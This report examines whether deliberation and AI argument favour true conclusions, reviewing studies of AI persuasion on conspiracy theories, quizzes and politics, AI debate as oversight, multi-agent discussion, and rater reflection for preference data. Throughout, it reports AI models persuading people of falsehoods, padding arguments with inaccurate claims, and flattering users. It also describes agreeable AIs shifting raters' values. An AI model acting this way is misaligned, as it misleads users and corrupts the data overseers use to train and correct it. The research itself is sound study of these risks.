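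A sect that converted every newcomer to the same opinion could pass all five tests. Its members would give the same answer whatever the order, wherever they started, a month later, after any objection and whoever was speaking. To detect this, researchers would have to vary the facts. If they told some people about a city where a ban would prevent two injuries instead of 20, support for the ban should be lower among them. If support is exactly the same, people are probably not basing their answers on the reasons they give.

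### Agreeing about what is in dispute

Agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the discussion was sound, because unsound discussions produce agreement too. Suppose that 80% of sound discussions end in agreement, and that 60% of unsound ones do, because of majority pressure or a shared bias. Someone who gave a discussion a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to only 57% on learning that it ended in agreement.

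List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked for another kind of agreement, which they call meta-agreement. People have it when they see a choice in the same terms, even if they want different things. For example, people discussing electricity might come to see the choice as one between low cost and a clean environment, with coal cheap and dirty, wind clean and expensive, and gas in between. Each person then picks a favourite and ranks the other options by how far they are from it.

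This can prevent a well-known problem with majority voting. Suppose a city has three options and three equally large groups of voters.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ban cars | Charge drivers | No change |
| Group 2 | Charge drivers | No change | Ban cars |
| Group 3 | No change | Ban cars | Charge drivers |

Two thirds of voters prefer a ban to a charge, two thirds prefer a charge to no change, and two thirds prefer no change to a ban. Whichever option wins, a majority would rather have one of the others. A charge limits driving less strictly than a ban but more strictly than no change, and the problem would disappear if nobody ranked this middle option last, as only Group 3 does.

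List and colleagues measured the largest share of people whose rankings fitted a single line of this kind, using 13 issues from nine deliberative polls. This share rose by an average of 10 percentage points after deliberation. Agreement on the best option rose in only four of the 13 cases and fell slightly on average. The share rose most, from 52% to 80%, on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue, although people remained about as divided over which policy was best.

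The evidence that discussion caused the change in New Haven is fairly good. Half the participants discussed tax first and half the local airport, and in both groups all or most of the increase on tax came during the period when they discussed it. But the three issues that had already received a lot of public attention, such as whether Australia should become a republic, showed no overall increase. People might also have copied their rankings from politicians they support. List and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that the average increase was 15 points among participants who ended up better informed and only 5 among the rest. This is suggestive, though better-informed people may also know more about what their party's politicians think.

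Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that meta-agreement is very demanding and leaves little room for different ways of seeing an issue. The voters in Group 3, for example, may put the charge last because it would let the rich keep driving while everyone else had to stop. If discussion persuaded them to think only about how strictly each option limits driving, majority voting would work smoothly, but their concern about fairness would disappear from the debate.

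A less demanding aim is for people to agree on which facts and concerns are in dispute, without having to arrange every option along a single line. Dina and Erik would have achieved this if both recognised that they expect the same effects and differ over how to weigh injuries against sales. An organiser could check by asking Dina to write down Erik's reasons and asking Erik whether she had got them right. Even if she had, they could both have forgotten to consider the night-shift workers.

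## Does AI argument favour true conclusions on contested questions?

Swapping Farah's and Gus's sides averages out the difference in their skill, but each may still argue harder for the view they hold. AI allows a cleaner test, because researchers can tell the same model to argue for a claim with half the participants and against it with the other half, using almost identical instructions. If the true side persuades more people, the advocate's skill can't be the reason.

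A model may still put less effort into arguing for false claims, because developers train many models to avoid deceiving people. It may argue weakly or refuse to argue at all, so researchers have to check that it followed their instructions.

### Conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The result left open whether people were responding to the truth or would have responded to any fluent argument full of facts.

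In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each participant then discussed the theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment the average starting belief was 55, so people had about as much room to move up as down. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a fall in belief was nearly always a move towards the truth.

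| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Difference in favour of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | +6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | +9.2 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | −2.4 |

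The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, and the newer models do not consistently favour either side. A fourth new model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theories when told to promote them, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their conspiracy theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But on average, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than the arguments against it.

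Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, partly because it did not argue for the theory in about 15% of those conversations. When it did, it kept 64% of its usual effect, although few of its claims were false. It could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context.

An instruction to be truthful would help even less with a value-laden question. Someone can argue for or against a gun ban without saying anything false, so the instruction would not stop either advocate from making their case.

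True conclusions fared much better when the measure was what people would post in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of participants willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than nine points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, or may worry about looking foolish. Either way, a public statement can be a poor measure of how much an argument changed someone's mind.

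### Questions with a known answer

For quiz questions, researchers can estimate the wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong rates. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people and paid some of them for answering two-choice questions correctly. Some worked alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random.

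| | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| No persuader | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude's deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by 15 points and its truthful ones raised it by only 12, because far more people could be misled than corrected. Claude was still more likely to correct someone who would have been wrong than to mislead someone who would have been right. Of every 100 people, about 30 would have been wrong alone, and Claude corrected roughly 12 of them, or 41%. About 70 would have been right, and it misled roughly 15 of them, or 22%. The truth advantage, which is the difference between these two rates, was therefore about +19 percentage points, compared with about +15 for human persuaders. These rates are estimates, because the quiz takers did not answer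 before the conversation, and they assume that nobody moved away from the answer the persuader recommended.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that recorded people's answers before and after the argument. In it, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. After four practice conversations, each student discussed a question they were unsure about with GPT-4.5, which always argued against their answer. Of the students who were initially wrong, 76% switched to the right answer, while 82% of those who were initially right switched to the wrong one. That is a truth advantage of −6 points, which could be due to chance.

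In the Paris experiment, by contrast, no student abandoned a right answer, but an argument about the price of a bat is easy to check. Someone unsure about a physics question has much less to check the AI's explanation against. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only when people were already very confident in their answer. Perhaps these people know more about the subject and can spot where an argument goes wrong. This might also explain why the quiz takers did better, since 70% of them would have been right without help.

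People who can't judge an argument might still learn which adviser to trust. They did when Jones and colleagues told them the correct answer after each conversation. Consistently accurate advisers then persuaded them 67% of the time, and consistently inaccurate ones 21%. Without that feedback, accurate advisers persuaded them 38% of the time and inaccurate ones 48%, so people were no better at resisting an adviser that had always been wrong. People usually get no such feedback on contested questions.

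### Political opinions

Most political opinions combine facts with values, so researchers can check the claims in a political argument but often can't score its conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models argued for an assigned position. The researchers then used an AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

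The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, not all of them accurate. Models told to focus on information moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. The instruction to focus on information also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. When the researchers combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training, they estimated that almost 30% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

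The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training another way made models more accurate without making them noticeably less persuasive. The inaccuracies may be a by-product of making many claims quickly. This is a little reassuring, because it suggests developers could improve accuracy without reducing persuasiveness. But it also means persuasiveness is a poor guide to accuracy.

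AI is becoming more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, successful persuaders and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, on social and political issues. If AI now outdoes these experts, whoever chooses which side it argues for has a great deal of influence over people's opinions.

### Two models arguing before a judge

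Giving people the other side of the argument may limit that influence. In the first conspiracy experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims that the AI had made for the theory. Belief fell by 19 points, to almost six points below its level before the first conversation. But the experimenters also told participants that the first AI had misled them, and people considering a contested question don't have anyone to tell them which side was lying.

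In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a human or weaker model decides which is right. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. If it is, a judge could supervise models that know more than she does, and developers could train models to be honest by rewarding them for winning.

The best-known early success was a reading test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not.

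| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% right | 48% right |
| One adviser, arguing for either answer | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In further tests with an AI judge, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made it less accurate. A skilled advocate for the wrong answer misled the judge less when an equally skilled opponent could reply.

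Much of debate's success here came from the hidden story, which supplied almost everything Laughlin and Ellis thought a demonstration needed. Everyone accepted that the story settled the question, and the debaters had all the relevant information. They could also quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text, so a judge who had never seen the story could recognise good evidence. In a debate about banning cars from a city centre, a quotation from a traffic study might settle how many injuries a ban would prevent, but there is no text that both sides accept as settling how much an injury matters compared with lost sales.

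Scientific disputes fall between these cases, since there is evidence to quote but people may not trust it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges heard either a debate or a single adviser, who argued for the right answer about half the time. We can work out the truth advantage from their results.

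| | Wrong-to-right rate | Right-to-wrong rate | Truth advantage | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 45% | 15% | +30 points | 63% → 70% |
| One adviser | 46% | 31% | +15 points | 61% → 60% |

Debate did not correct a larger share of wrong answers than a single adviser did, but it led judges to abandon only half as many right ones. The single adviser also had a positive truth advantage, but accuracy still fell slightly because most judges had started out right.

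Among judges who started at least 70% confident, debate moved 33% of the wrong ones to the right answer and only 13% of the right ones to the wrong answer, so the wrong judges probably didn't switch more often simply because they were less sure. Debate also raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges, which is hard to explain if people only accept arguments that suit their side. The 68 judges each took part in several sessions, so the 896 sessions are weaker evidence than they would be if each had a different judge. Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims only with AI judges, so we don't know whether people with firm views on the climate would respond in the same way.

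Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates in which the debaters had no text hidden from the judges. The topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human accuracy from 41% to 58% (from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 judges), while a single adviser made no clear difference. Because fewer than half the judges were right at first, random switching alone could have raised accuracy to about 50%. With so few judges, chance could also account for the remaining gain.

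AI judges did not reliably benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall may have been due to chance. This matters because developers may want to replace human judges, who are slow and expensive, with AI.

These debates were all about facts. Training models to win debates would teach them what judges find convincing, whether the debates were about a story or about values. When Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive, they could check that accuracy rose too. Nobody could check this for a value-laden question, so a model that became better at winning might only have become better at exploiting what its judges already wanted to believe.

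### Discussions among language models

Developers can also have several models discuss a question and then vote on the answer. Discussion costs more than an immediate vote, so it should produce better answers to justify the expense.

AI argument usually doesn't favour true conclusions on contested questions. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model answer questions on seven tests. With one model, Qwen2.5-7B, an immediate vote was right 76.9% of the time on average, compared with 73.8% for the best kind of discussion and 72.1% for a single copy. On arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time, and discussion never did better than 84%.

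Choi and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, discussion should not be expected to improve the average copy's accuracy. In their model, a copy's confidence depends on how many points it gives each answer. Suppose each copy starts with three points for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then sees five answers from the group and adds a point for each. On average three of the five will be right, giving it six points to four, and its confidence stays at

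(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 60%.

If four of the answers happen to be right, its confidence rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. Discussion can move a particular group either way, but it does not tend to move groups towards the truth.

Voting can still help. If five independent copies of a model are each right 60% of the time, their majority will be right 68% of the time. That gain disappears if discussion makes them all agree without improving their average accuracy.

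The proof assumes that the copies count each other's answers without judging the reasons for them. People solving the married-person puzzle did judge the reasons, since one person with a good argument could persuade the whole group. In the experiments, the copies' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round, which suggests that these models made little use of good arguments.

Discussion did beat voting on a few tests. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, discussion scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting. The roles may have brought out different knowledge, but the gap is small.

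One of the seven tests used preference data. Discussion and voting each matched the rater's choice about half the time, as guessing would. The "correct" answer was only what the rater had preferred, and a thoughtful group could have had good reasons to disagree, so this result does not show that the models chose worse replies.

Discussion can also make answers less accurate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups of three made up of stronger and weaker models. On common-sense questions, every group did worse after discussion than if it had voted immediately. On a general-knowledge test, the accuracy of a group with one middling model and two weak ones fell from 40% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Models with the right answer were most likely to abandon it when no other model in the group agreed. Instructions that promised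 a reward for correct answers did not fix the problem.

Wynn and colleagues counted more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but this may be because their groups started with more right answers than wrong ones. Carro and colleagues made a fairer comparison by looking at models that were outnumbered. In panels of similar models, a model that was right gave way to a wrong majority more often than a model that was wrong gave way to a right majority. In more diverse panels, the outnumbered models that were wrong gave way more often.

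So it matters whether the models in a group differ. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to know the same arguments and make the same mistakes, and voting can't remove a bias they share. Different models can supply what the others lack, but the groups Wynn and colleagues tested show that adding weaker models can also make the results worse. Both 2025 studies used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

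*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with more recent models and questions that have no agreed answer. Some questions came from the news and others from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers gave each copy of a model some of the relevant facts and told it which side to start on. Over three rounds of discussion, the copies came to agree and mentioned fewer and fewer of the important facts. In the worst case, their answers lost 72% of the facts that could have affected the judgment. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost between about a fifth and two fifths, far fewer than GPT-4.1.

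Some of this may just be summarising, since a copy could take a fact into account without repeating it. But once a fact drops out of the discussion, the other copies can no longer learn it, much as in Stasser and Titus's groups. The final verdicts also stayed close to what the model would have said without discussion. Telling copies to disagree therefore had a limited effect, perhaps because they had no independent view to defend, like a devil's advocate who secretly agrees with the group.

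Debates between models from different companies involve real disagreement, but the result then depends on which model changes its verdict. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had pairs of models discuss 1,000 dilemmas of the same Reddit type. In the first round, GPT-4.1 decided that the writer was not at fault in about 80% of cases, compared with about 55% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The pairs agreed immediately on most dilemmas, and on the rest the models differed in how they revised their verdicts. If one model changed its verdict on 80 of 100 disagreements and the other on the remaining 20, the second model's view would prevail four times as often, whether it had better reasons or just tended to keep its first verdict.

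## Which limits apply when a person reflects before stating a preference?

Developers usually collect preference data from one rater at a screen, not from a debate. Suppose Hana has to choose between two replies to a man who has quarrelled with his sister. Reply A tells him he had every right to be angry, and reply B suggests that he ring her and apologise. Hana could pick one in ten seconds, but the developer wants to know which she would prefer after some thought. The developer could get her to think first in at least five ways.

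| Procedure | What Hana does before choosing | Who supplies reasons against her first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Reads both replies, does something else and comes back | Hana, if anyone |
| Written reasons | Writes down why she prefers one reply | Hana, if anyone |
| List of considerations | Reads a fixed list of points to weigh, such as honesty and kindness | Whoever wrote the list |
| AI critique | Reads an AI's account of the faults in each reply | The AI |
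| AI dialogue | Answers an AI's questions about her choice, and perhaps its guesses about what she values | Hana and the AI |

When Hana thinks alone, nobody who prefers reply B examines her case for reply A. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that she will mostly find reasons for the reply she already liked, and so become surer without becoming more accurate. The syllogism experiment by Trouche and colleagues fits the prediction about accuracy, since people who wrote down a justification did no better afterwards.

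### More thought, stronger views

In 1973 Sadler and Tesser gave people a likeable or a dislikeable partner, then had some of them think about the partner and distracted the rest. Compared with distracted people, those who thought about a likeable partner liked them more and those who thought about a dislikeable one liked them less, even though they had no new information. The thinkers also listed more thoughts that fitted their opinion than distracted people did, but about the same number that didn't fit it.

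In psychology, the mere thought effect is the finding that more time to think makes attitudes more extreme. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011) refer to repeated demonstrations of it in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) describe Abraham Tesser's 1978 explanation that thinking about something brings people's ideas about it into line with their overall opinion of it.

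Hana can therefore have the same effect on herself as a like-minded group would. Suppose three out of every four reasons she thinks of favour reply A. After four reasons A leads by two, and after 12 it leads by six. If she adds the reasons up, her view becomes more extreme, but if she averages them, the extra time doesn't change it. She learns little from the extra reasons if she would think of them whenever she liked A, just as Carla learns little from friends who could find six arguments for almost any policy.

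Putting a view into words may strengthen it further, as repeating it did in the groups that Brauer and colleagues studied. A form that asks Hana to choose, explain and then confirm makes her express the same attitude three times. Explaining her choice could even create the view she is supposed to be reporting. In the choice-blindness experiments in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), people made up reasons for answers they had never given, and their attitudes changed in ways that lasted.

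A delay should do less harm if Hana spends it on something else, since distracted people's views did not become more extreme. It might also let a passing mood wear off, but it gives her no new reasons.

### Jam, posters and college courses

Giving reasons can also change which option people prefer. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Before rating the five jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.55 among students who wrote about their subject and only 0.11 among those who analysed the jams. (A correlation of 1 would mean the same ranking,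 and 0 would mean no relationship.)

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria. A jam's chunkiness is easy to describe, so people give it more weight than it had in their first reaction. Hana might likewise write that reply A is clearer, because clarity is easy to describe, and talk herself out of a sound feeling that reply B would help the man more.

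However, the students who gave reasons may not have made a mistake. Someone who likes a jam that experts dislike isn't wrong about what she likes. The students' ratings also closely matched the reasons they gave. Most of them tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up or forgotten the tastes. In an early version of the experiment, five students explained their reaction to each jam straight after tasting it. They agreed with the experts more, but five students are too few to be conclusive.

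A later experiment used the students' own later opinions as the standard instead. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) had students choose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. This is a better test for preference data, since the developer wants Hana's considered view, not an expert's. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged, though, that analysing reasons might lead people to attitudes that are better informed in some respects. Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) adds that most of the students had little experience of talking about art, and that the researchers thought the effect most likely among non-experts. A rater who compares replies for a living may have the vocabulary to avoid the effect.

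None of this justifies telling raters not to think. Later evidence has weakened the bolder claim that people make better complex decisions when distracted. In an early study, 60% of people picked the best of four imaginary cars after a distraction, compared with 25% after conscious thought. But in a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% picked the best option however they had decided. According to the MIT Press Reader, the experimenters had also decided which car was best, sometimes giving cupholders as much weight as fuel economy. When researchers asked people how much each feature mattered to them, most chose the car that scored highest by their own weights, whether or not they had stopped to think.

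The task in Wilson and Schooler's second study is closer to using a list of considerations. They compared 243 students' preferences for college courses with expert opinion, and had some of the students evaluate every attribute of every course. These students distinguished less sharply between courses than the control group did, and their choices agreed less with the experts. One possible reason is that a long list reduces the weight of whatever matters most. If Hana scores reply B six points higher for kindness and the two replies equally on five other qualities, the average gap is only one point, although kindness may be the only one she cares about here.

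### An AI that asks questions

An AI can at least raise objections that Hana wouldn't think of. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, compared several kinds of AI help on contentious American policies in two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. On gun regulation, people with extreme positions became more moderate after an AI asked them to set out their arguments than after they reflected in writing. The transcripts suggest this happened because people considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. This fits the idea that solitary reflection lacks an opponent. However, a moderate position is not necessarily a better one, and the effects had partly faded a month later.

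Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, tested an AI questioner on people labelling data for AI systems. Each of 133 people labelled a product review that might be sarcastic and a sentence that might state that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The AI then asked for their evidence and for other possible readings, and they could change their labels.

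After the conversations, people said they were "very sure" of 85% of their labels, up from 58%. Accuracy could be scored only for 71 of the labels about places, where it rose from 54% to 65%. These results are better than the argumentative theory predicts for someone thinking alone.

Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from people switching to "not stated", which was the right answer for 45 of the 71 labels. People do seem to have examined the sentences, because wrong "stated" labels fell from 25 to 16 while right ones fell only from 18 to 17. The AI sometimes wrongly insisted that a sentence had to state the relationship outright, which could have pushed people towards "not stated" whatever the sentence meant, but a general push would have removed right and wrong "stated" labels alike. Some people might have corrected themselves without the AI, and the experiment had no group that looked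 again without it.

People changed only 6% of their labels for sarcasm, which has no agreed definition, but they again became more confident. The AI's most common type of message approved the person's label, although the developers had instructed it to question people. One participant called it "an echo chamber" and another thought anyone could "steam roll" it. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might object more persistently.

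### An AI that agrees

Sycophancy in AI means excessive agreement with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, looked at Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other forum members. On average, 11 leading models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to a less flattering one. They were also half a point less willing to make amends. Both groups talked to an AI, so some of the gap may have arisen because the less flattering version made people doubt themselves.

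The version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. It found the same reluctance to take responsibility after a single conversation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites Rathje and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that sycophantic AI makes people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme.

Nobody could check who was right in those personal conflicts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) used a task with a known correct answer, in which people had to discover a rule about numbers. When the AI supplied examples that fitted a user's guess, the user was less likely to find the rule and more confident in their answer.

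This can happen to a careful person. Suppose the rule allows any whole number from 1 to 100, but Hana is 50% confident that it allows only even ones. Each even number has a 1 in 50 chance of being drawn under her rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the true one, so each one she sees doubles the odds in favour of her rule. After five, she is 97% confident. This is correct if the numbers were drawn at random. But if the AI chose even numbers because she had mentioned them, she would have seen them under either rule and should still be at 50%. Random numbers would probably have included an odd one, which would have shown her that her rule was wrong, because the chance of drawing five even numbers in a row is only 1 in 32.

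Sycophancy can enter preference data in two ways. The AI that helps Hana reflect may agree with whatever she says first, or one of the replies she is judging may flatter the person it addresses. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality. Even a small preference matters, because if raters pick the flattering reply 55% of the time, a system that learns to give the more popular reply will flatter nearly every time. Cheng and colleagues argue that training on users' approval rewards flattery. If so, a developer who uses a system trained this way to help raters reflect may bring that bias back into the data.

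### An AI that takes no side

An obvious precaution is to forbid the AI to recommend anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 American adults, who wrote advice for people facing dilemmas such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told to help them think without recommending an action or promoting any value. Others read a fixed AI-written list of the considerations already in the dilemma. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

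People who had talked to any of the three AIs gave personal interests more priority relative to social ones than people who had read the list, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. This was mainly because they rated self-enhancement values, such as achievement, higher. Their concern for others hardly fell. After another dilemma without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

The AI's choice of topics may have caused the shift, but the conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the list, so the extra thinking could have contributed. People's opinions of the AI did not predict how far their values moved, so a developer could not find the problem by asking raters whether the AI seemed fair. The shift is largest when the conversation ends, so it most affects raters who choose right then. Rahman, Sadek and Desai suggest recording values before the conversation or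 asking again later.

An AI that does take sides can have longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots instructed to change people's moral judgments had effects that persisted two weeks later. Writing assistants can influence people less openly. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that people who wrote with an assistant set to favour one side of a debate later reported views that leaned the same way. In similar experiments that Rahman, Sadek and Desai describe, most people did not notice the influence, and warnings did not reduce it. If Hana accepts an assistant's suggestions while writing down her reasons, some of those reasons will not be hers.

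An AI critique carries a similar risk, because one system controls how closely each reply is checked for faults. This resembles the COVID-19 experiment's single-adviser setup, in which judges abandoned right answers twice as often as they did in a debate. A developer could instead have one AI criticise reply A and another criticise reply B, with equal space for each. But the COVID-19 claims were factual, so we can only guess how much this would help with a choice like Hana's.

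### Building a model of one person's values

The most ambitious procedure turns the conversation itself into preference data. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people what it means for a computer-controlled character to behave respectfully. The character collected apples on a grid of orchards, some of which belonged to others. The procedure had five steps:

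1. The person watches a few varied examples of the character's behaviour and explains whether each is respectful.
2. An AI guesses which features the person is going by, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard, and suggests others.
3. The person says whether those features matter to her. If her idea of respect has changed, she goes back to the first step.
4. The system finds an example it is unsure how she would judge, and asks her about it.
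5. The AI uses the whole conversation to predict how she would judge new examples.

For the fourth step, the system calculates its uncertainty as

*U* = 1 − |*p* − *q*|,

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". If these are 90% and 10%, *U* is 0.2, and if they are 55% and 45%, it is 0.9, so the system would ask about the second example.

In the orchard study, the AI's predictions matched people's own labels 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases. In a second study, nine people judged what a driverless car should do in an accident, and the figures were 65% and 53%. But an ordinary statistical model with 30 labelled examples from each person reached 79% in the car study and 59% in the orchard study. The dialogue seems most useful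 when people disagree about what a word means and the developer has few examples from each of them. The system used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier account of the work, reports that the researchers did not train any agents with the results.

The 68% is hard to interpret because participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue, and at least five of the 21 had reconsidered what they meant by respect after the AI suggested other features. Suppose someone at first cares only about whose orchard the character is in, and the AI asks whether picking up rubbish matters too. If she decides it does, her later labels will reflect this, and the system will predict them better partly because it prompted the change.

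Blair and colleagues would not regard this as a fault, since they think people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. On that view, Hana may have no settled preference between the two replies for the AI to distort. But the AI then helps determine what she ends up preferring. Researchers could measure its influence by randomly varying which features it suggests. If people come to care about whichever feature it suggests, such as rubbish or politeness, their final preferences depend heavily on the suggestions.

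### Which limits carry over

Some limits on group argument apply directly to a person like Hana, while others change or disappear. In the table, "observed" means researchers saw the limit while collecting preferences or labels for AI systems, and "inferred" means the evidence comes from other settings.

| Limit | What happens to it when one person reflects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| There is no answer key | Carries over directly | Observed: Blair and colleagues could score predictions only against each person's own labels |
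| People look for reasons on their own side | Carries over directly, and alone she has nobody to object | Inferred from the syllogism and mere-thought experiments |
| Political loyalty affects how people judge evidence | Carries over directly, though the effect is probably modest | Inferred from experiments with data on gun bans |
| The order of cases changes the verdict | Carries over directly | Inferred from moral dilemmas |
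| A like-minded group hears one-sided arguments | Takes another form: her own thoughts, or an agreeable AI, replace the group | Partly observed: Khadar and colleagues' AI mostly approved labels; greater extremity is inferred |
| The more skilful advocate wins | Takes another form: whoever writes the list or instructs the AI has the advantage | Partly observed: the AI's suggestions changed some people's definitions of respect |
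| Members fail to share what they know | Takes another form: she has no other members to learn from | Inferred from the student-government experiment |
| Members give in to the majority | Absent | Follows from the procedure |

Hana may feel some social pressure from an AI even without a majority. One participant in Khadar and colleagues' experiment found the AI "very insistent", and many kept talking to it until it approved their label, although they could have stopped earlier.

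The AI's influence is also harder to average out than the quirks of people thinking alone, because an AI that talks to every rater can give them all the same bias. In the values experiment, people's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.84 points, so the average of 1,000 people would have a chance error of about 0.03 points. A shared shift of 0.4 points would be about 15 times larger. Using several AIs may not help much, since three models from different companies all moved people towards personal interests.

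## Which limits apply when raters or citizens deliberate together?

If Hana talked to a rater who preferred reply B, she would hear objections she was unlikely to think of alone. But raters who talk to each other can give in to a majority. Whether discussion improves the data depends partly on why the raters disagreed.

### Raters who argue before they relabel

Several experiments on discussion between raters use one of Khadar and colleagues' tasks, in which raters judge whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a certain place. Under the task's rules, a sentence that calls someone the president of Botswana counts, because national officials live in the country they serve, but one that says someone works in a city does not.

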